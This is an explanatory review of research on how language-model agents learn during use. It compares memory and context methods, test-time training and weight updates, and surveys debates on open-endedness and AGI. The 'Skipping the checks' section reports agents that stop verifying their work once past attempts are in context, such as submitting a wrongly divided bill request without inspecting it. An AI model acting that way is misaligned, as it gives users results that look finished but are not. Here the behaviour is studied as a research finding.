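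|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 |

GEPA learned most from the first block, then lost nearly all of it. Meta-Harness kept the first habit but never learned the second. All three methods ended with average gains of 4.5 to 4.8 points, so the averages alone don't distinguish forgetting from failing to learn.

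Chen and colleagues attribute GEPA's loss to its single set of instructions for all tasks, in which new rules overwrite old ones. ReasoningBank avoids this when tasks are very different, because it is unlikely to retrieve a lesson from a science experiment when given a question about a database. It fails when two requests look alike but need different handling. Across four sequences of such requests, the methods improved final accuracy by an average of only 1.4 to 3.7 points.

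One remedy is to give each type of task its own memory. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this on code repair, storing checked skills by task family and retrieving them only for that family. Over 27 sequences, this scored 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so sharing a memory was slightly worse than never updating it. But separate memories help only if the agent can tell which family a task belongs to, and Chen and colleagues' agents did not receive family labels.

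### Another attempt at the same problem

Frozen models look much better at using experience when they can retry a problem. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, gave models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet up to 20 attempts at each problem. All the earlier attempts stayed in context, along with any feedback on them. The problems came from six tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Tu and colleagues also tried methods that carry experience from one problem to another, with these average scores:

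| Experience available to the model | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Earlier attempts at the same problem, no feedback | 66.8% |
| Earlier attempts with the model's own criticism | 71.0% |
| Earlier attempts with the best feedback | 79.3% |
| Solutions to other problems | 62.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, from other problems | 62.7% |
| ACE, from other problems | 64.0% |

A model's criticism of its own work adds no outside information, so by Li and Shi's argument the rise from 66.8% to 71.0% comes from better use of computation. The further rise to 79.3% depended on outside information, either test results for code or a statement that an answer was right or wrong. Such feedback can make a problem much easier. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that is told after each attempt whether it was right can find the answer by elimination. Tu and colleagues treat their results with correctness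 feedback as an upper limit, because real users often can't provide that feedback.

The effect of false feedback is some evidence that the models were responding to what they were told. When Tu and colleagues told them that every answer was right, or that every answer was wrong, scores fell by an average of 7.6% on AIME and 2.6% on a test of scientific knowledge. GPT-5 classified 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right, and attributed 47.7% of them to feedback. Models with higher initial scores generally gained a larger share of the improvement still available to them, with an average correlation of 0.5.

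The low scores for Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE don't show that memories of other problems did harm, because the retry methods used much more computation. On AIME, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 74.7% with 11,000 tokens, while repeated attempts without feedback scored 74.1% with 107,000. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of experience from the effect of the amount of computation.

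Tu and colleagues also tested whether a condensed record would work better than the complete attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse with the condensed record. Its best score on AIME was 60.0% with the full record and 50.0% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a difference of three problems out of 30. On one coding test, the scores were 57.8% and 51.6%. Condensing may have removed intermediate reasoning that the model still needed.

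### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. AIME problems share little structure, and Asawa said that solving the first probably won't help someone much with the second. That may be why Wang and colleagues' policies didn't help on AIME. This lack of shared structure also means Tu and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE mostly on problems that gave them little to reuse.

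*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence for coding, research and language tasks. In one, earlier tasks are designed to produce partial solutions, evidence or procedures that will be useful later. In the other, such reuse is left to chance. Good and bad memory designs were hard to tell apart on the chance sequences, while the planned sequences showed clearer differences in how well agents learned new things. On chance sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* also builds in opportunities for reuse, with 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the size of the gain varied widely by model and domain.

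Feedback also affects how much a system improves. The system with the highest gain on Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, gained least on poker and the disease studies. In poker, a good decision can lose money because of the cards, so the result of one hand is weak evidence of how well the agent played. In the disease task, the agent gets no score between studies and has to judge its beliefs by comparing the data. In the database task, by contrast, it finds out when an answer is wrong.

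The best form of memory probably depends on what the model needs to remember. Wang and colleagues found that a short policy worked better than the full record, while Asawa and colleagues mostly found the reverse, as did Tu and colleagues. A good strategy for Twenty Questions fits in a few lines, so a summary loses little. A database has dozens of separate details, and the agent can't know in advance which ones a later question will require. The newer models may also be better at finding what they need in a long text.

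Plain history can't stay the best choice forever, because each new task makes the text longer, and longer text takes more computation to process. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 poker hands, while an employee might deal with thousands of cases. Asawa doesn't know whether plain history would still work well over that many. He expects methods that change the weights to do better in the long run, though none have been tested on his benchmark yet.

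## Does updating the weights during use work better?

Weight updates could preserve what a frozen model loses when a conversation ends. If a few steps of gradient descent stored the rule "multiply by three" in a model's weights, the model could answer 12 when someone opened a new chat and typed only "4". But it might also answer 12 to someone who typed "4" for a different reason.

### Practising on the problem itself

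Test-time training means updating a model's weights while it is in use. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input grid into its output and apply it to a new input. The answer for the new grid is hidden, but the example pairs include their answers, so the system can practise on them:

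1. It hides the output of one example pair and treats that pair as the question, with the other pairs as examples. A puzzle with three pairs gives three practice questions.
2. It makes more questions by reordering the examples, rotating or flipping the grids, and swapping colours, up to 250 per puzzle.
3. It takes a small number of gradient steps on these questions, changing only a small add-on called an adapter.
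4. It answers the real question in several rotated and flipped versions, turns the answers back, and submits the two that come up most often.
5. It discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

If $\theta$ is the frozen original weights, $\phi$ the adapter, $D$ the practice questions and $L$ the model's error on one of them, each step is

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi\sum_{d\in D}L(d;\theta,\phi).$$

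The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, or about 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

This procedure raised an 8-billion-weight model from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public validation set. With another team's 8-billion-weight model, BARC, it reached 53.0%. Much of the improvement depended on how the designers built the practice questions. In tests on 80 puzzles, leaving out the rotated and recoloured copies cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. In Chollet's terms, the system had a good deal of prior knowledge, because its designers knew that a rotated puzzle keeps its rule and had already trained the model on artificial ARC-like puzzles.

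A second test gives a cleaner comparison between updating the weights and using context alone, because it used no rotations or preparatory training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks, the model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its context and 57.8% after also training on the same ten. Accuracy rose most on tasks with a regular pattern, such as matching brackets. It fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires working through steps in order.

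Reasoning models have since beaten the ARC result without training on each puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% on the same validation set, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later solved a similar share of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. These scores show that a model can solve such puzzles without test-time training, but not that the method has stopped being useful, because these models are very different from one with 8 billion weights.

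### Rewarding the popular answer

A competition mathematics problem comes with no solved examples to practise on. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, let the model vote on the answer instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer, $y^*$, stands in for the correct one. An attempt $y$ earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it matches $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded attempts more likely:

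$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(y,y^*)\right].$$

If 30 of the model's 64 attempts at a problem end in 204 and 20 end in 196, the update favours the reasoning that led to 204, the most common answer. On the AIME 2024 competition, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained repeatedly on the test questions, but without their answers. Training on one set of problems also improved its scores on others, so it had not just memorised answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

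A vote adds no information from outside the model, so Li and Shi's limit applies here too. If the popular answer is wrong, the update reinforces the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer's share of the vote can grow from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour a less probable one. Taking more samples helps only with the second problem.

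Software can check formal proofs, so the theorem prover AlphaProof had a better training signal than a vote. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system generated a set of easier problems for each test problem and trained on them by reinforcement learning. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. TTT-Discover, a 2026 method by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also uses reinforcement learning on a single target problem.

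### Training on the text being read

Any text can supply practice questions, because a model can try to predict each token before reading it. Saka tested the simplest version of this on models that had no special preparation for it. The model read a document in chunks of 128 tokens. After recording the prediction loss $\ell_t$ on each chunk, Saka took one gradient step on some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers,

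$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla_W\,\ell_t(W),$$

and reset the weights before the next document.

These gradient steps cut prediction loss by 5–8% in standard attention models and by under 1% in linear-attention hybrids. One comparison tested the small Qwen3-1.7B, a standard attention model, on extracts from 20 books. Letting the model see the whole 32,000-token extract instead of only the last 2,000 tokens barely lowered its average loss, from 3.093 to 3.091. Adding gradient steps to the short window lowered the loss to 2.922, which means the model gave the correct next token about 19% more probability on average than it did without them.

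The updates did not help the model remember what the text said. Saka asked models questions about long documents under three conditions. On a test of finding facts in 4,000-token documents, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with the whole document in view and 32% with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. It scored 31% when it trained on the whole document before answering with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. In the other tests, training also recovered none of the lost accuracy. Saka concludes that the updates had adapted the model to the document's vocabulary and style.

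A model might make better use of such updates if its developer trained it to expect them. Tandon and colleagues did this with TTT-E2E. As the model reads, it takes one step for each batch of $b$ tokens (about 1,000):

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

TTT-E2E's training optimizes the starting weights $W_0$ to predict well after the updates, whereas ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well as they are. The training algorithm therefore has to calculate how a change in $W_0$ would affect every later step. The resulting 3-billion-weight model predicted texts of 128,000 tokens slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size and processed them 2.7 times as fast.

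But when Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of that length, the ordinary transformer retrieved it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E only 6%. TTT-E2E's attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, and the weight updates had not preserved a detail that looked irrelevant. For TTT-E2E, this result doesn't support Saka's suggestion that training a model in advance lets it store specific associations in its updated weights.

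Titans, a 2024 architecture by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, belongs to a related family that trains a small memory network inside a layer. For each token, the network $g$ takes a gradient step towards predicting the token's value $v$ from its key $k$:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla_W\lVert g(k;W)-v\rVert^2.$$

Tandon and colleagues tested a similarly built method at a length of 8,000 tokens. It lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.818, while TTT-E2E lowered it to 2.805.

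### Combining failed attempts

The practice text can also be the model's own reasoning, or that of other models. In TTT-Consolidate, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, the system collects eight attempts at a problem, $R_1,\dots,R_8$, and trains an adapter to predict them from the question $Q$:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\alpha\,\nabla_\phi\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log p_{\theta,\phi}(R_k\mid Q).$$

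The model then answers from the question alone, without the attempts. Without preparation, updating on the attempts would mostly teach the model to repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the adapter's starting values on thousands of problems, rewarding values that led to a good solution after the update. The target solutions came from much stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

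On problems where at most three of the eight attempts were right, TTT-Consolidate scored 35.4%. Majority voting scored 22.2% with 13 attempts and about 9% more computation, but these problems put voting at a disadvantage because the right answer is rarely the most common one. Letting the same model think for longer is a fairer comparison. TTT-Consolidate beat that by 7 to 10 points when some attempts were right, but scored nearly 5 points lower when all were wrong.

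Two further tests suggest that the adapter combines reasoning from different attempts. When the researchers trained a separate adapter on each attempt and took a vote, the score was 10.3 points lower. They also took problems where most attempts were right and swapped the final answers of right and wrong attempts, leaving the reasoning unchanged. TTT-Consolidate lost between 5 and 17 points, while one method that read the attempts in context lost up to 64 points, apparently because it had been counting answers.

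### Context and weights on the same tasks

These experiments use different models and tasks, so their gains don't show whether it is better to store experience in the context or in the weights. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and UC San Diego, published a direct comparison. They tested the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments, in five different orders, and scored each task before the agent learned from it. The tasks were 22 bug reports for the Python project xarray, 21 file-management jobs using simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

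The context methods replayed complete past attempts, with their results, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when this space was full. The weight methods trained a LoRA adapter that persisted from task to task, in one of two ways:

- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail with no partial credit, there is nothing to learn from.
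- SDPO is a form of self-distillation. A copy of the model sees extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and the adapter trains the model to match the copy's token probabilities without that information.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the best context policy throughout:

| Method | Bug reports | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
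| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Using context alone gained 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for the better weight-update method. Even the worst of the four context policies, at 43.5%, beat GRPO alone. By the end of the bug-report tasks, the policies that also kept failed attempts could fit only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks in context.

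Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the average by another 2.2 points. The combination did better in four of the five orders, but one order accounted for more than half of the total difference, so luck may have contributed. The benefit is clearer for a weaker context policy that also kept failed attempts. GRPO raised its average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved it in all 20 combinations of environment and order.

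GRPO did best relative to context on the database, where it was 0.4 points ahead. The database also had the longest sequence, so weight updates may catch up as experience accumulates. But the lead was small, and context had helped least there. Longer tests in the other environments would show whether length was the reason.

The evidence is mixed. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat context on a task with adversarial instructions. They also cite WHALE, a method by Kim and colleagues that alternates between improving the harness and improving the weights. Its results suggest that which of the two limits performance more depends on the domain.

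### Skipping the checks

With past attempts in context, the agent soon almost stopped looking up how the simulated apps worked, because those attempts showed the right commands. It also skipped checks that the current task still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first.

In one file-and-app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, including the payer, and request each roommate's share. In one attempt without adaptation, it found only one roommate and asked for $59.50. In one with past experience in context, it found all three roommates but asked each for $31.25 and submitted immediately. In one with GRPO added, it correctly asked each for $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. Out of 16 attempts per condition, the agent succeeded in 6 without adaptation, 10 with context and 16 with context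 and GRPO. It inspected the final result in 6% of attempts with context alone and 44% with both.

GRPO partly restored checking in all four environments while keeping most of the savings from context. On the bug reports, for example, the agent searched the code less but more often reran a test after making a change. GRPO rewards whole attempts that succeed, and those often include checks. SDPO restored checking less consistently. It learns from a copy of the model that has been given a hint, and Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that this copy checks less because the hint makes checking less necessary.

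It is also uncertain how much the checks themselves raised the scores. Reading back a request for $31.25 would not reveal that the division behind it was wrong. In one database task, the agent failed all 16 times under every method, even when it queried first, because the grader required a row order that the instructions didn't specify. Experiments that force or forbid checking would settle this. A written instruction to check before submitting might also restore checking with fewer resources than training. The model ran with its reasoning mode off, and a stronger model or a reasoning model might skip fewer checks.

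### Storing a fact and storing a conclusion

Saka also tried to put specific facts into the weights. The obvious method is to train the model on a sentence that states a fact until it can complete the sentence. After 20 passes over each of 100 facts, Qwen3.8-27B completed all of them in their original wording. It answered 78% of rephrased questions in the same plain question-and-answer layout, but only 30% in the normal chat format. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% in the chat format, so the training had mostly taught it to complete a particular pattern of text.

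After Saka wrote 30 facts into the smaller Qwen3-4B, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that drop came from answers that left out the required marker, but the score still fell from 86% to 72% under more lenient grading. The writable weights had changed by less than 0.5%. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge showed no loss, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop in mathematics.

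A different training objective worked much better. In Saka's test, the model had to judge whether sets of three whole numbers followed a hidden rule. Training on a sentence stating the rule left the model able to recite it but no better than chance at applying it. Saka then used distillation, which copies the effect of the sentence:

1. With the rule $s$ in its prompt, the model judges a set of new cases.
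2. Saka removes the rule and trains an adapter until the model gives the same judgements without it.

Formally, the adapter minimises

$$\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\big\Vert\,\pi_{\theta,\phi}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is a case and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with the rule in its weights and 0.84 with it in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, scored 0.88 both ways.

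At a low learning rate, distillation did little damage to the model's other abilities. In a similar test, the model's mathematics score changed by no more than 1.5 points, although its weights had moved further than when Saka wrote facts into them. How far the weights move is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an update does. But after a stronger update, trained on the correct answers at four times the learning rate, the model scored 0.995 on the hidden rule and became much worse at following a different rule in its prompt (from 0.77 to 0.59). It had learned the hidden rule so firmly that new instructions had less effect, as with the model that answers 12 to every "4".

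Distillation can only copy what the model could already do with the rule in its context. The model also chose from just 24 possible rules in this test. It needed the weight update only to keep using the rule without the text, not to discover it.

### What an update costs and how to keep it

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens of notes, and training them into an adapter means processing a million tokens of practice material. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so the update takes about as much computation as reading the notes 300 times. For fewer than 300 requests, leaving the notes in context would take less computation. The break-even point is higher if the system stores the keys and values it has already computed, because it doesn't have to process the notes again for each request.

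The added time and computation vary with the method. Saka's gradient steps made reading take 1.34 to 1.49 times as long. TTT-E2E is fast in use, but its initial training took 3.4 times as long as an ordinary transformer's on texts of 8,000 tokens. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, GRPO needed 32 attempts and eight training steps for every task, while the context-only agents made the same number of attempts with no training steps. An adapter for one user or company also has to be stored and loaded separately. It fits only the model it was trained on, whereas a text note can go straight into the context of a new model.

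Akyürek and colleagues discarded the adapter after each problem, which prevents damage from building up but loses what the system learned. When they instead trained one adapter for all the ARC puzzles, it solved 24% fewer than separate adapters did, probably because the puzzles look alike but have conflicting rules. On BIG-Bench Hard, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. The model can tell those tasks apart by their instructions, and practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three.

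Other designs protect what the model learned in training from later updates. TTT-E2E does this by adding a second, frozen network beside each one it updates. *TIMA* (2026), by Sui, Fu and colleagues, freezes the main model and updates a small memory network beside it. This network turns recent events into eight vectors that the main model reads like extra tokens. After each turn, a gradient step changes the memory network so that the agent's latest reasoning and action would have been more predictable. TIMA stores several such networks and starts each new task with the one whose past tasks were most similar.

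On household tasks, TIMA beat a text-based memory system by up to 26.3%. But the models were older ones with 3 and 7 billion weights, and the bank already held lessons from 300 successful attempts per benchmark. TIMA's updates use no outside feedback. The system ignores turns in which the model was uncertain, but a confident mistake would still get through and become more likely, much as a popular wrong answer does in Zuo and colleagues' method.

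Mirtaheri and colleagues tested trained agents with parts removed. On bug reports it had already seen, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its adapter and its stored attempts, 32.1% with only the adapter, and 23.6% with only the stored attempts. It therefore kept some of what it had learned without the stored attempts in context, though this could include memorised solutions. On the file tasks, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, possibly because it had been trained with past attempts in context and depended on them.

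### Which experience needs the weights?

On the present evidence, facts and other exact details belong in context or in files. The attempts to store them in the weights were unreliable, and Saka's attempt damaged the model. A rule that fits in a sentence works about equally well in the context or the weights, so the choice depends on how often the agent will need it and whether the context is short of space.

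The case for updating the weights is stronger for habits and skills that are hard to write down. The checking that GRPO restored is one example, although an instruction might have worked there too. Another is a legal test in which the model picks out what a court decided in an earlier case. Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% with no examples and 66.5% with a few in its prompt. After Saka trained an adapter on 1,024 labelled examples, the model scored 77.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and Saka did not try putting all 1,024 examples in context. But this is the kind of knowledge Lee had in mind when he wrote about hunches, because a thousand cases can improve a lawyer's judgement without giving the lawyer a rule to write down.

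All the language models in these weight-update experiments had 32 billion weights or fewer. A small model has more to gain from training on its current task, because a frontier model may already have the skill or be able to infer it from a few examples.

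## Does open-ended intelligence require learning on the fly?

If training keeps widening what models can do from the start, learning during use might matter less and less. Critics reply that the world will always contain something training left out, and that a system that can't keep learning will eventually stop producing anything new.

The two sides often mean different things by "learning on the fly." Some mean that a system must use new information in some form, while others mean that its weights must change. "Open-ended" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean anything from versatile to endlessly inventive.

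### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as proofs, aircraft designs or game strategies. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict the later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are novel and learnable.

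Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's average error in predicting artifact $T$ after studying the first $t$. The artifacts are novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead. For every $t$ and every later $T$, there must be a $T'>T$ with

$$\ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T).$$

They are learnable if studying more of the sequence always helps, so that for any $t<t'<T$,

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T).$$

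In an endless series of mathematics textbooks, each building on the last, a student who has read $t$ volumes might predict volume $T$ with an error of $T-t$. After volume 3, the error is 2 for volume 5 and 7 for volume 10, so the later book is more surprising. After volume 9, the error for volume 10 falls to 1, so reading more makes the same book less surprising, and the series meets both conditions.

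A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once a viewer knows that every pixel is random, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the viewer can't use past channels to predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

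By this definition, a frozen model that gets the same prompt repeatedly, with its context cleared each time, isn't open-ended for any observer, however clever its answers are. Each answer is an independent draw from the same probability distribution, so later answers never become harder to predict. For an observer who has studied 50 answers, the 1,000th is exactly as hard to predict as the 100th, so $\ell(50,1000)=\ell(50,100)$.

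Some part of an open-ended system therefore has to change between one artifact and the next, but the model's weights can stay fixed. Hughes and colleagues' examples of open-ended systems include Voyager and FunSearch. In Voyager, GPT-4 played Minecraft and saved working programs to a library for later use. In FunSearch, a language model kept proposing variations on the best programs so far, which led to new results in pure mathematics. The language models in both systems were frozen, and the change came from the growing store of programs.

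The change can also happen in training. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, produced a series of strategies during training, and Hughes and colleagues treat these as the artifacts. Each strategy could beat people who had studied the earlier ones. A finished AlphaGo with fixed weights is only one artifact in that series. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a new model every few months could be an open-ended system even if none of its models learned anything while in use.

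A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network.

Their argument that advanced AI needs this property is short:

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person.
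2. People keep discovering new knowledge and technology, and this process is open-ended.
3. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be open-ended as well.

They add that larger fixed datasets won't be enough, because the system will have to create, refute and refine its own explanations while interacting with a source of evidence. This argument rules out a system that never encounters anything new, but it leaves open whether what the system learns should go into context, files, weights or the next model.

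### Necessary by definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". An argument for learning on the fly follows almost at once:

1. General intelligence is the efficient acquisition of any skill a person can acquire.
2. No training can cover every such skill in advance.
3. A generally intelligent system must therefore acquire some skills after training.

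The starting definition is reasonable and the conclusion it supports is modest, though anyone who judges intelligence by what a system can already do will reject the definition. Chollet sees little difference between adapting to a new task and learning on the fly. "It sounds like the same thing to me", he told Patel at an ARC-AGI event. In that sense, GPT-6 Astra learned on the fly when it worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights fixed.

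In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues still considered frontier models' reasoning limited to areas their knowledge covered (*ARC Prize 2025*). Astra's results eight months later suggest that this limit has weakened, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached a stricter requirement in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, meaning the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on storage. The argument runs:

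1. AGI must match an educated adult on all ten abilities.
2. An adult remembers what happened at work last week, while a frozen model with a cleared context does not.
3. Such a model isn't AGI, even if it gets full marks on the other nine.

Hendrycks and colleagues see a very long context as a workaround that hides the gap, and suggest that an adapter that continually adjusts the weights might be a lasting solution. But an agent that reliably saves and reloads files can also tell its user what happened last week. Whether it passes depends on whether its files count as part of the system, a question one could also ask about a forgetful person's diary and their memory. The definition also describes a well-rounded adult rather than an endless source of discoveries, and a system could score zero on storage yet still produce new mathematics for years.

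### A world too big to store

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made an argument about data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025):

1. Language models learn mainly from material that people produced, and the best of it is running out in areas such as mathematics and coding.
2. New theorems and technologies lie beyond what that material contains.
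3. Further progress must therefore come from data that agents generate by acting and observing the results.

Silver and Sutton imagine agents with a continuous stream of experience over months or years, such as a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and adjusts its advice. But AlphaProof, their own example of success, didn't need this. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, mostly during training. If a developer can collect the relevant experience before release, Silver and Sutton's argument supports learning from experience but not learning during use.

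Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have since founded a company called Oak Lab, try to close this gap in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview. They call their argument the big world hypothesis:

1. The world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents.
2. Whatever an agent has stored is therefore a rough approximation and will be wrong in places.
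3. An approximation works best when it fits the part of the world the agent is in, and nobody can prepare for every part.
4. Every agent therefore has to keep learning.

Javed's example is a drone that has to navigate by echolocation, like a bat. To train it in advance, a company would need experts who already know what realistic data looks like, but it wouldn't need them if the drone learned from its own flights. One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers keep finding and correcting errors in the simulation. That is a good answer, since it means learning from the real world still takes place. But the engineers do that learning between versions, and the cars could operate without learning as they drive.

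The hypothesis is a strong argument for some kind of adaptation, but a weaker one for storing it in the weights, which are also far too small to hold the world. Sutton and Javed therefore need a further premise, that only weight changes can create new concepts. A language model's concepts come from training, and in their view new context only lets the model apply them. Javed allows that some of what an agent learns can stay in context, but says "you still need to be able to update the weights". He points to people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, and no written instructions would change that on the first day, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet.

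The difference in storage capacity gives their view some support. A million tokens of text take up about four megabytes, while a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 250,000 times as much. Files can be as large as the weights, but the model can use only the parts it finds and loads.

The premise about concepts has become harder to defend. Sutton said in the interview that he could think of essentially no AI system that had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed for some odd counterexample. GPT-6 Astra did this with the programs it wrote for the maze game tu93. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. Astra's shorthand for lengths and rotations was new, but the ideas of length and rotation came from training, so Javed's claim is still open.

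Javed accepts that some products already learn in a limited way. The coding company Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data pooled from many users. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Updating the model on one person's stream of examples instead tends to destroy older knowledge. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move, and continually adding new random units to the network. Javed thinks this wouldn't work on existing models because a model would need to learn this way from the start.

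### An employee with no second day

Patel (2025) is less concerned with discovery than with ordinary work:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice.
2. A model loses most of this when a session ends, and a written summary can't carry it all over.
3. Models therefore can't do most people's whole jobs until they can keep learning.

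In June 2025 he estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032.

Patel agrees that models learn within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result. By the end of the session, its understanding of his taste is gone. He also found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction, because the summary of the session had left out the reason for the optimisation.

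Patel argues that notes can't replace practice by imagining a saxophone student who makes one attempt and is then replaced by another, who has only the first student's written notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he extended this to an endless line of students and concluded that none of them would ever play well on a first try. He wrote that the experience has to accumulate in "the brain" at some point.

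The example is persuasive for the saxophone, but playing the saxophone is a physical skill, and words help least with physical skills. Much office work consists of text, so a model that reads an editor's past corrections gets some of the practice itself, not just a description of it. How much of a job must be learned through practice, as the saxophone must, is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between jobs.

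The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed Patel's diagnosis in a comment on the essay. He agreed that learning on the job was very useful, but thought something else held models back on most tasks. In software engineering, for instance, models of the time couldn't match a person who had three hours, usually because they got confused or acted badly. Three hours is too short for months of experience to explain the gap. Greenblatt also thought that people learn on the job by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but that these were differences of degree.

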